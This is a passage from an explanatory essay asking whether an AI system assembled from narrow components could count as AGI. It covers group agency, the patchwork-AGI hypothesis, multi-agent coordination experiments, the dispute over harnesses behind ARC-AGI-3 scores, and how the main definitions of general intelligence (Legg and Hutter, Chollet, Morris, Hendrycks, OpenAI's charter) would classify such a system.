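Shared memory is another possible sign that components act as one system. It matters more when something one part records changes what another part does later than when two programs merely save files on the same disk. Similarly, a shared goal is not enough by itself. Two rival drug companies may both want to cure the same disease, but they remain separate because neither adjusts its work to help the other.

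The last candidate for what makes components one system is an ability that none of them has alone. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift, but that doesn't make them a lasting system. An aeroplane is a better example, because its parts stay joined and each depends on the others throughout the flight.

| Mark | Folder of programs | Example system | Example system with lasting memory and a standing goal |
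|---|---|---|---|
| Routing between parts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared memory | No | Only during a request | Yes |
| Shared goal | No | Only the current request | Yes |
| Abilities no part has | Only with a person's help | Yes | Yes |

None of these marks settles line 2 by itself, but together they separate the example system from the folder. Some engineers use a definition that favours the critic. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) count a system as a single agent if one language model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one loop, even when it uses tools, and as a multi-agent system only if several language models communicate. By that definition, a language model that coordinates twenty narrow programs is one agent with twenty tools. Line 2 is therefore easiest to defend when the components are as simple as the builder says they are.

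In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe a more demanding kind of unity. They argue that a company or a court can be an agent in its own right if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them. One of their arguments concerns votes on connected questions. Suppose three programs vote on whether the samples may fly, which requires a valid permit and safe packaging.

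| Program | Permit valid? | Packaging safe? | May fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each program is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from both. To be consistent, the group has to overrule one of these majorities. If it follows the votes on the two conditions, it will conclude that the samples may fly, which two of its three members deny. So counting what the members believe about a question does not always show what the group believes about it.

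The example system is probably not a group agent. Its components answer different questions, so they never vote, and the system has no goal that lasts beyond a single request. But line 2 doesn't require it to be an agent, and something can be one system without having goals, as a calculator is.

### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the idea of group agents to AI. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, each of which falls short of AGI. The agents would have different skills and tools and would pass each task to whichever could do it best. On this view, AGI might resemble a mature economy more than a single machine.

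Their reasons are partly economic. The most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. That creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that directs work among them. How quickly the agents become a network depends on the cost of connecting them. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent reduce that cost by letting agents find and use one another's skills.

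For example, four AI agents could work together on a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends, and Agent A then writes the summary. Tomašev and colleagues say that the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can.

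That is true as they describe it, but it may show less than it seems to. B differs from A partly because it has a search tool, and D because it can run code. If A could do the whole report with those tools, the group has made up for missing access rather than missing intelligence. The example supports line 1 more strongly if A would still fail with every tool. Anyone who claims that a group can do something its members cannot should therefore test each member with all the group's tools.

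The hypothesis also differs from the builder's proposal, in which the company chose its twenty components and knows that it joined them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that developers who deliberately build a modular AGI could add safeguards as they go, and they worry more about a network that nobody designed as a whole. Such a network might accumulate skills slowly, or a better coordinating program might suddenly make much more use of the agents already in it. The researchers think a patchwork AGI might even form without a central coordinator, if agents bought or borrowed one another's skills.

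There may be no clear moment when such a system arrives. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but nobody is responsible for testing an entire network. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups can do and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They could also map which agents communicate and look for stable, busy clusters that act as "intelligence cores". Because the change may be continuous, Tomašev and colleagues recommend following trends as well as setting thresholds.

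The first of these signs is the most useful because it concerns ability directly. It still needs a threshold for "enough fields", so it cannot replace a definition of AGI. The communication map is weaker evidence, since a network of payment computers is also stable and very busy, but nobody considers it a mind. Researchers could use the map to find a cluster, but they would then have to test what the cluster can do.

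If a network may include people, almost any network can reach human-level ability by asking a person, which would make the patchwork AGI hypothesis trivial. Tomašev and colleagues answer that whether such a network counts depends on what the people do. A network that sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow or physical jobs would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

In the example system, a courier who carries the samples to the airport would not change the classification, but a clerk who notices that the airline refuses dry ice and works out a new plan would, because she would be supplying the general ability herself. A company could find out how much its staff contribute by recording how often they correct the system, then repeating some of the requests they corrected without their help.

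*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible pathways from AGI to superintelligence. Because that pathway starts from AGI, it offers little support for the claim that narrow components can reach AGI.

### Information that only the group has

Information theory gives one way to test whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on only when the switches are in different positions. If all four combinations of switch positions are equally likely, knowing one switch's position gives no information about whether the lamp is on, while knowing both gives one bit. Researchers use the term "synergy" for information that the parts carry only jointly.

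In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1. In each round of a guessing game, every agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten agents guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so the group can hit most targets only if the agents guess different numbers.

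Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with an occupation, personality and values. In the third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do.

One of his measures compares the whole with its parts. Let V be the group's error, let X₁ to X₁₀ be the agents' guesses, and let I(A; B) be the information that A gives about B. The measure is

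S = I(V now; V later) − [I(X₁ now; V later) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V later)].

If S is positive, the group's current error predicts its later error better than the agents' separate contributions do. S can miss synergy because, when several agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it several times.

Combined tests on all the groups gave very strong evidence that S was higher than chance would explain in all three conditions. However, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance test, no more than chance alone would normally produce. The effect may therefore be real on average even though the test rarely detects it in a particular group.

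The conditions differed most clearly on another measure, how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's later error. It was close to zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive when agents thought about one another. Even then, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that these groups were stable because their members were aligned in pairs, not because of some more complex structure.

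This result supports treating unity as a matter of degree. With the same model and rules, different instructions made some groups behave more like a coordinated whole. The experiment doesn't show that the whole was more intelligent, because success rates did not differ significantly between conditions and Riedl did not compare the groups with a lone agent. He also notes that very simple systems can have synergy, as the staircase lamp does.

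In earlier trials of the game with groups of three to fifteen agents, each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, the odds for a group of fifteen are about 37% of those for a group of three (0.92¹² ≈ 0.37).

### What joining gains and loses

The guessing game was designed to require a group. Kim and colleagues instead studied when a group does better than one agent on the same job. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. One model was too old to run on two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

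The study compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In an independent group, agents work alone and a program joins their answers without checking them. A centralised group has a coordinator that divides the task and reviews the results. In a decentralised group, agents discuss the problem. A hybrid group has a coordinator and also lets the agents talk to each other.

The results varied enormously. The table gives the average change from the single agent's score for the best and worst kind of group.

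| Tasks | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Running commands on a computer | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, the single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and the centralised group 63.1%. In Minecraft planning, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the independent group 17.0%. The software and command tests used 20 problems for each combination, so one problem changes a score by five percentage points and small differences in those tests mean little.

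Records of the agents' work help explain the extremes. A financial question may require news, filings and figures, which several agents can look for at the same time but a lone agent must search one at a time. To build a wall in Minecraft, a lone agent took three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A centralised group gave the recipe to one agent, asked another to check supplies that everyone could already see, and left the only necessary work to a third.

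Because the total budget was fixed, each member of a group could do less work than a lone agent. Dividing the budget therefore caused some of the loss, and a company that could afford more computing might lose less. The comparison is still fair to line 1, since anyone choosing between one agent and several has to pay for the computing either way.

Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. The office tasks were an exception, because the single agent succeeded at 62.9% of them and the decentralised group still did slightly better. Their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly picked the best arrangement for 87% of the cases they had held back to test it.

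Checking greatly affected how errors spread. Unchecked mistakes multiplied wasted work by an estimated factor of about 17 in independent groups and about 4 in centralised ones. The effect on results was much smaller, with groups failing on average at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. An operator would notice most of these errors as extra cost.

The computing that agents require also limits how many are worth adding. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) counted the tokens, or small pieces of text, used by groups of agents building web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the group grew to about eight agents, then rose, while the total kept rising. These figures don't measure quality, but they suggest that a twentieth component may take many tokens to coordinate even if it lets the system do many new tasks.

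### How errors build up between steps

A long job can fail even when every component is good. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, then the whole job succeeds with probability

pⁿ.

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 5-step job succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and a 20-step job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish 90% of 20-step jobs, a system would need each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

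A coordinator that checks the work can change these figures greatly. Suppose it detects every failure and has the component try once more, with the same chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, a chance of 0.05² = 0.25%, and a job of 20 steps succeeds about 95% of the time. If the coordinator detects only half of the failures, the job succeeds about 59% of the time. Much of the system's reliability may therefore depend on whether the coordinator, which the builder calls narrow, can do the demanding job of recognising bad answers in twenty different fields.

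The calculation applies to single agents too, since they also work in steps. It counts against an assembled system only to the extent that joining components adds steps or makes each step less reliable. The Minecraft groups did both by passing work between agents that one agent could have finished alone.

### A theoretical case for assembled systems

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems of specialised agents should learn far more efficiently than one large model. Their argument starts from the curse of dimensionality. The more independent quantities a problem involves, the more examples a learner needs to cover the possibilities. If a single learner has to cover a space with D dimensions using N examples, its error shrinks roughly as

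N^(−1/D).

Now suppose the problem splits into K separate tasks, none with more than d dimensions, and each specialist gets an equal share of the examples. The total error is then roughly

K × (N/K)^(−1/d).

The second expression shrinks faster when d is much smaller than D. For example, with 20 specialists, D = 12 and d = 3, a million examples give the single learner an error of about 0.32 and the specialists a total error of about 0.54, ignoring the constants that a real problem would add. With a billion examples, the errors fall to about 0.18 and 0.05. The specialists do better only when there is enough data to make up for dividing it twenty ways.

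This conclusion depends on three assumptions. The first is that the tasks separate cleanly. Ngo's example of a laser fault whose solution lies in the software gives some reason to doubt this. The second is that the coordinator sends almost every request to the right specialist. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that routing gets harder as specialists are added, and they derive an optimal number of specialists, beyond which adding more makes the system worse. The third is that errors do not grow too much as they pass from one agent to the next. Liao and colleagues formally require only that a measure of this growth be finite, so the growth could still be very large.

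The weakest part of the argument is its comparison with a single learner that has no information about the structure of the problem and has to cover the entire space. Real models can learn such structure, and many contain a "mixture of experts", in which the model sends each input to some of its internal parts. Liao and colleagues accept that these models work on the same principle as their simplest assembled system. The mathematics therefore supports dividing the work, but it gives much less reason to divide it among separately built components.

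It does help the critic with line 1, because it gives conditions under which specialists could together cover a wide range of tasks. Whether human work meets those conditions is an empirical question, and the contrast between financial analysis and Minecraft suggests that only some of it does.

### Where the system ends

People who measure AI also have to decide how much of the software around a model counts as part of the system. This became controversial in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that an AI has to learn without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the same model scored 62.7% under the test's standard conditions.

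Both scores are genuine, and the difference comes from the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long so that the model can keep using earlier work.

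The two headline scores also used different reasoning settings. With reasoning at the maximum, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. With reasoning set to none, it still scored 96.7% in the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the change of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Many reports, including one of The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness, although the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

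OpenAI had raised the issue about five weeks before the release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

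In his response, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that people build for the test or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings open to every customer if testers report them and their cost. ARC Prize now publishes a standard score, which compares models under the same minimal conditions, and an adapter score, which measures a model with the memory its developer intended it to have.

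ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. For each game, Astra built tools such as a maze solver and a program to predict guards' movements. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. One model can therefore be the main component of at least three systems with different abilities, and each is reasonable to test for a different purpose.

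The adapter cannot play any of the games, but the memory it supplies raised the score by more than a third of the whole scale. This matters for the objection because a builder who lists what each part can do alone could easily miss an effect of this size. The result also strengthens the case for shared memory as a mark of unity, since moves that share no reasoning are a little like moves made by different players.

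A comparison on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, is harder to interpret. Johan Land joined several models into a system that scored 72.9%, and days later an upgraded model scored 84.6%. This would fit Shah's prediction that single systems overtake structured ones as resources grow, if the upgraded model is a single system. But its developer has not disclosed how it is built, including whether it combines several attempts or models before it answers, so one assembled system may have overtaken another.

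The same uncertainty applies to Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of its release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) praised its ability to build symbolic models of the games but complained that outsiders knew little about how it worked. People outside a company often see only a single name and a single text box, which don't show how many components the system has.

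### Separating the coordinator from the components

Almost all of these measurements come from systems with a general model at the centre. Every agent in Kim and colleagues' experiments was a language model that could attempt any of the tasks alone. Riedl's agents were copies of one general model, and Astra needed help with memory rather than skills. The results show what happens when people organise general models well or badly, but they provide little evidence about whether purely narrow parts could add up to a general system.

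Even strong supporters of coordination tend to start from a general model. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) argues that the main obstacle to AGI is that language models lack a layer that selects relevant knowledge, checks conclusions, remembers commitments and decides when to stop. But he also considers the language model necessary, because without it the layer would have nothing to organise. If he is right, the critic has an argument that coordination matters, but the builder is no closer to showing that the parts can be narrow.

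An experiment could separate the components' contribution from the coordinator's. The company would test its twenty components first with a simple dispatcher, which follows a fixed list of request types, and then with a general language model as coordinator. It would also test each coordinator without the components. Half of the requests should be of kinds that the system's builders did not anticipate. Suppose the results were as follows.

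| Coordinator | Without components | With twenty components |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-list dispatcher | 0% | 30% |
| General model | 50% | 90% |

Replacing the dispatcher with the general model raises the score by 50 points without the components and 60 with them, or 55 on average. Adding the components raises it by 30 points with the dispatcher and 40 with the general model, or 35 on average. The two averages add up to the full 90%. Economists call this way of dividing credit the Shapley value. With these invented figures, the general model gets more of the credit than all twenty components together, and the builder could not claim to have used only narrow parts.

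To test the builder's claim more directly, the company could run another version with a coordinator trained only to choose components, pass their results along and ask for another attempt. The coordinator could not write any part of an answer, so it would score zero by itself. If this system also reached 90%, including on the unfamiliar requests, that would be good evidence that narrow components can produce broad ability when joined well. Soares's dilemma would then be much weaker, unless the coordinator had learned general planning to choose so well. A score near 30% would suggest that the broad ability in the earlier test came from the general model.

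## What the definitions of general intelligence say about an assembled system

The coordinator experiment would show how much the example system can do, but someone would still have to decide whether that is enough for AGI. Line 1 of the objection refers to every task used to define AGI, and the main definitions differ on what those tasks are. To give the critic the best chance, suppose that each of the twenty components performs its task as well as a skilled person. The coordinator keeps notes during each request and deletes them afterward. No part changes after the company finishes the system.

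### Performance summed over every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a definition that would apply to any machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and concluded that most of them describe an ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They turned that idea into a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

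Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ whose behaviour a computer could simulate. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, so it can represent a game, an exam or a day's work in a hospital. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which never exceeds 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

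The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers gives 58 as the next.

The formula does not describe the inside of the agent. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be an algorithm or even a person pressing keys, and they say they do not care whether it looks intelligent on the inside. They therefore fully accept the critic's line 3. But the example system would probably get a very low score.

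They use Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, to explain why. Chess is a fairly complex environment, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing anywhere else. Having many more skills can still add very little. In the simple model of twenty skills, the finished system could do 15,504 tasks. If each took 1,000 bits to describe and the system did them all perfectly, they would add 15,504 × 2^(−1000) to its score, or about 10^(−297). A single game that takes 20 bits to describe could add far more, up to about one millionth.

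One such game has two buttons and rewards the player for pressing a different button from last time, with the reward halving each round. A program that records its last few moves and rewards would soon learn to alternate, but a coordinator with a fixed list of request types would not. Legg and Hutter rank even a very basic learner of this kind above Deep Blue, and it might well outrank the example system too.

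The coordinator could change this result without any permanent learning. The formula lets an agent's next action depend on everything that has happened during the test, so a coordinator that noticed the pattern in its notes would get credit for it. A coordinator built on a general language model might do that. As in the coordinator experiment, the score could depend more on the coordinator than on the twenty components.

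The formula measures degrees of intelligence but sets no threshold for AGI. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Human performance can't serve as the threshold either, because Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. They suspect the result might be unimpressive, since much of the brain is specialised for processing what human senses detect. Nobody can calculate K(μ) exactly, so a tester could only estimate an agent's score from a sample of environments.

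The result also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be a simple environment and Deep Blue would score much better. Legg and Hutter suggest using only very simple languages, but admit they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their focus on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That criticism matters here because the weighting gives the Osaka shipment almost no weight compared with a two-button game. Genewein and colleagues still use the score to formalize progress in AI, though they would also accept expected performance over some other very broad set of tasks.

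### Efficiency at learning new skills

Developers can raise a program's skill at a known task by building in more knowledge or by training it on more data, and neither need make it any better at the next task. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

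to a system's intelligence. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system still has to work out for itself, beyond what it started with and what the training cases require. Chollet averages the result over a chosen range of tasks and gives more weight to tasks that people value.

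Suppose the shortest program for a task is 1,000 bits long. A component that engineers prepared for the task already contains 950 of those bits, so its priors are 0.95 and it has at most 0.05 left to work out. Its ratio is therefore at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. A learner that starts with 100 bits and gains 200 from practice has to work out the other 700, so its ratio is 0.70/(0.10 + 0.20), or about 2.3. If both end up equally skilled, the learner gets at least 44 times as much credit.

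Chollet calls a finished program for a particular task a "skill program", and says that one written by an engineer is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. The example system's twenty components are skill programs in this sense, so he would not call them intelligent systems. The intelligence that made them belongs to the company's engineers and to whatever training methods they used.

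If the coordinator finds a new order in which to call the components for a kind of request nobody planned for, it has in effect written a small program. Chollet counts an engine that writes programs to solve unfamiliar puzzles as an intelligent system. This gives some support to the critic's earlier claim that recombining fixed parts is a form of generalisation, but only when the coordinator does the recombining itself.

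In Chollet's account, a system made of separate parts can still count as intelligent. He remarks that companies, markets and science as an institution fit common definitions of intelligence, but people don't call them intelligent because they are not human-like enough. He also regards general intelligence as a matter of degree, relative to a range of tasks. People can still compare a machine with a human by choosing tasks that both can learn, setting a level of skill, and measuring how efficiently each reaches it.

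His ARC-AGI tests apply this idea. They rely on a few kinds of knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, so that test-takers start with similar knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the current version, measures efficiency by the number of moves a player needs to solve a game the first time they see it. To beat the test, an AI has to be at least as efficient as people, on average, across games that its developers have not seen.

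The example system has no component for an unfamiliar game, so the coordinator would have to work out the rules alone. The company could train an extra component on practice games, but Chollet wants to discount skill gained through such training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also questions whether such tests measure general intelligence or only aptitude for one class of puzzle. If they measure only that aptitude, a system with a well-trained component might pass without being able to learn much else.

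### A grid of performance and breadth

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) classify AI systems by performance and by breadth, which is either narrow or general. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a Virtuoso narrow system.

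According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one principle behind the grid is to focus on capabilities, not the processes that produce them. The company may therefore use as many components as it likes. Another principle is to include metacognitive tasks, in which a system monitors or improves its own thinking. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", as reprinted in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

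The example system cannot learn a new skill, so it belongs in the narrow column, at about the Competent level. Chess programs are in the same column, even though the example system can combine its components for thousands of tasks. Learning matters more than a single task because people use it to acquire most of their other skills. This answers the critic, who might object that one missing ability should not outweigh so many others.

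Other researchers have proposed finer divisions that suit the example better. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* adds a middle column called "Broad", for diverse and complex tasks across several fields. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as either present or absent, and propose five degrees based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. Under either scheme, the builder and the critic would both have to accept that the whole system is more than narrow but less than fully general.

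### An exam in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test for this is an exam based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human ability tests. The exam has ten parts, each worth 10%, and a system needs 100% to count as AGI. The paper reports scores for models from 2023 and 2025.

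| Part | What one item asks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Find the probability of a dice result | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | Plan a trip that fits several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
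| Storing long-term memories | Recall an earlier grocery list | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Match a shape with its rotated copy | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Because the example system deletes its notes after each request, it scores zero for long-term memory storage and can score at most 90% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a system with 90% overall and zero for long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

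Other researchers think the total hides too much. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system with 90% of the marks for speed and none for storing memories would still gain nine points from its speed, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything should count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an ordinary average, so strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, falls much further when one score is very low. With full marks in nine parts and nothing in the tenth, the ordinary average is 90% and the geometric mean is zero. If the tenth score rose to 10%, the two would be 91% and about 79%.

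The builder would find it difficult to pass the exam by making one component for each part, because many items need several abilities at once. One item is a question about the plot of a film, which requires sight, hearing and memory together. The system could misunderstand the story even if one component transcribed the dialogue and another labeled the pictures, both perfectly.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a missing ability. A language model that cannot store memories may reread an enormous record of past work each time, which takes a lot of computation and stops working when a job takes weeks. A model that recalls facts unreliably may look them up with a search tool. Searching hides both the unreliable recall and the lack of any memory that grows with the model's own experience.

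Every component of an assembled system is a tool that supplies something the coordinator lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues object to such tools only when they replace just part of the missing ability. They suggest that a long-term memory might itself be a module that keeps adjusting a model's internal settings as it gains experience. If the company gave the example system a searchable file of past requests, the system could probably recall last week's grocery list. But it might still fail an item that asks it to keep applying a user's preferences without a reminder, because nothing would prompt it to search the file.

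### Work that people get paid for

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). This definition doesn't mention how the systems are built, so a builder can't use it to argue that a system isn't AGI because its components are separate. The plural "systems" even seems to allow for several systems.

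Autonomy is a bigger problem for the critic. The example system works without help once it has a request, but someone at the hospital has to notice that samples need to be moved and request it. A strict reader would say the system is not highly autonomous. But it could meet the condition with the same twenty components if the company gave the coordinator a standing goal and let it find work for itself.

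The word "most" sets a threshold but leaves open what to count. Suppose an office has ten kinds of task, and the system outperforms people at six of them, which account for 40% of the wages. The system passes if the tester counts tasks but fails if the tester counts wages.

A fixed system can also stop being an AGI under this definition because work changes. If the system outperforms people at 55% of work in its first year, and each year 5% of that work changes beyond its abilities, its share will be 0.55 × 0.95², or just under 50%, after two years. It would then no longer qualify, even though it had developed no fault. Goldfeder and colleagues complain for a similar reason that nobody can properly assess this definition, because a tester would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

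A cruder version of the economic definition considers only profit. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also generate billions. A chess program and a translator could together pass the profit test if they sold well enough, so the test cannot distinguish general systems from narrow ones.

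### Adding a component that builds components

If the company adds a component that builds and trains other components on request, and changes nothing else, the result is the "extended system" in the table below.

The change matters most under Chollet's definition. He says that an algorithm that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, while each finished network is only a skill program. The extended system contains both, so its score would depend on how much information it needed to learn each new skill. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play, and a component that needed that much experience would score low even if the networks it produced performed well.

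Learning speed also matters in Legg and Hutter's definition. In the two-button game, the reward halves each round, so a system that spent ten rounds building a suitable component would have less than 1% of the total reward left. The extended system would score well only if it learned simple patterns almost immediately, which a good coordinator might do better than a new component.

The ability to learn new skills could move the system from narrow to general AI in Morris and colleagues' classification. It would still have to perform well enough at most tasks to reach a high level of general AI. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, the extended system could keep up as work changed, but it would not be more autonomous in the sense of finding its own work.

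The exam set by Hendrycks and colleagues distinguishes between learning a skill and remembering an experience. A system can learn to read music and still forget that it met a particular violinist yesterday. The new component would improve the memory score only if it also trained a part that stored the system's experiences.

| Definition | Example system | Extended system | Sets a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
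| Legg and Hutter | Very low score, unless the coordinator adapts during the test | Higher if it learns quickly | No |
| Chollet | Little credit, and only for the coordinator | As intelligent as its learning is efficient | No, but allows comparison with people |
| Morris and colleagues | Narrow | General if it can learn a wide enough range of skills | Yes, one for each level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI, at most 90% | AGI only if it stores experiences and passes everything else | Yes, 100% |
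| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI on a strict reading of "autonomous" | Same, until it can find its own work | Yes, but "most" is unclear |

None of these definitions excludes the example system for having separate parts, so the builder's favourite reason for denying that it is an AGI fails. But none of them clearly counts it as an AGI either, because learning something new is a cognitive task that people can do and the example system cannot. Line 1 is therefore false of this system, although it may be true of another system built the same way.

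The builder could insist that the new component is also narrow because it only makes components. But even if that is its only task, a component that could efficiently acquire any skill a person can would be highly general by Chollet's measure. Soares's dilemma would then apply, since one part would contain the general ability. If the component could only train new image classifiers, it would be narrow in a more useful sense, and adding it would leave most of the table's entries for the example system unchanged.

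### The claim that humans are not general

The last three definitions in the table compare machines with people, and some researchers deny that human intelligence is general. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that evolution specialised humans for the tasks that helped them survive. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human chess player ever, but a program running on an ordinary modern computer plays far better. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it.

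Chollet gives more systematic examples of the limits of human intelligence. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, are worse at it in three, and are effectively unable to do it in four. Chollet still calls an AI as broad as a human "general", as long as everyone understands that the breadth has limits.

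Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun's side had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

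That reply is right about the fraction, but few people need a machine that can handle every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. That average gives every problem the same weight, including an enormous number with no pattern. Chollet points out that the problems people meet in this universe are not evenly distributed. Legg and Hutter also weight problems unequally, so the theorem does not show that their scale is meaningless, even though no real system could reach the top of it.

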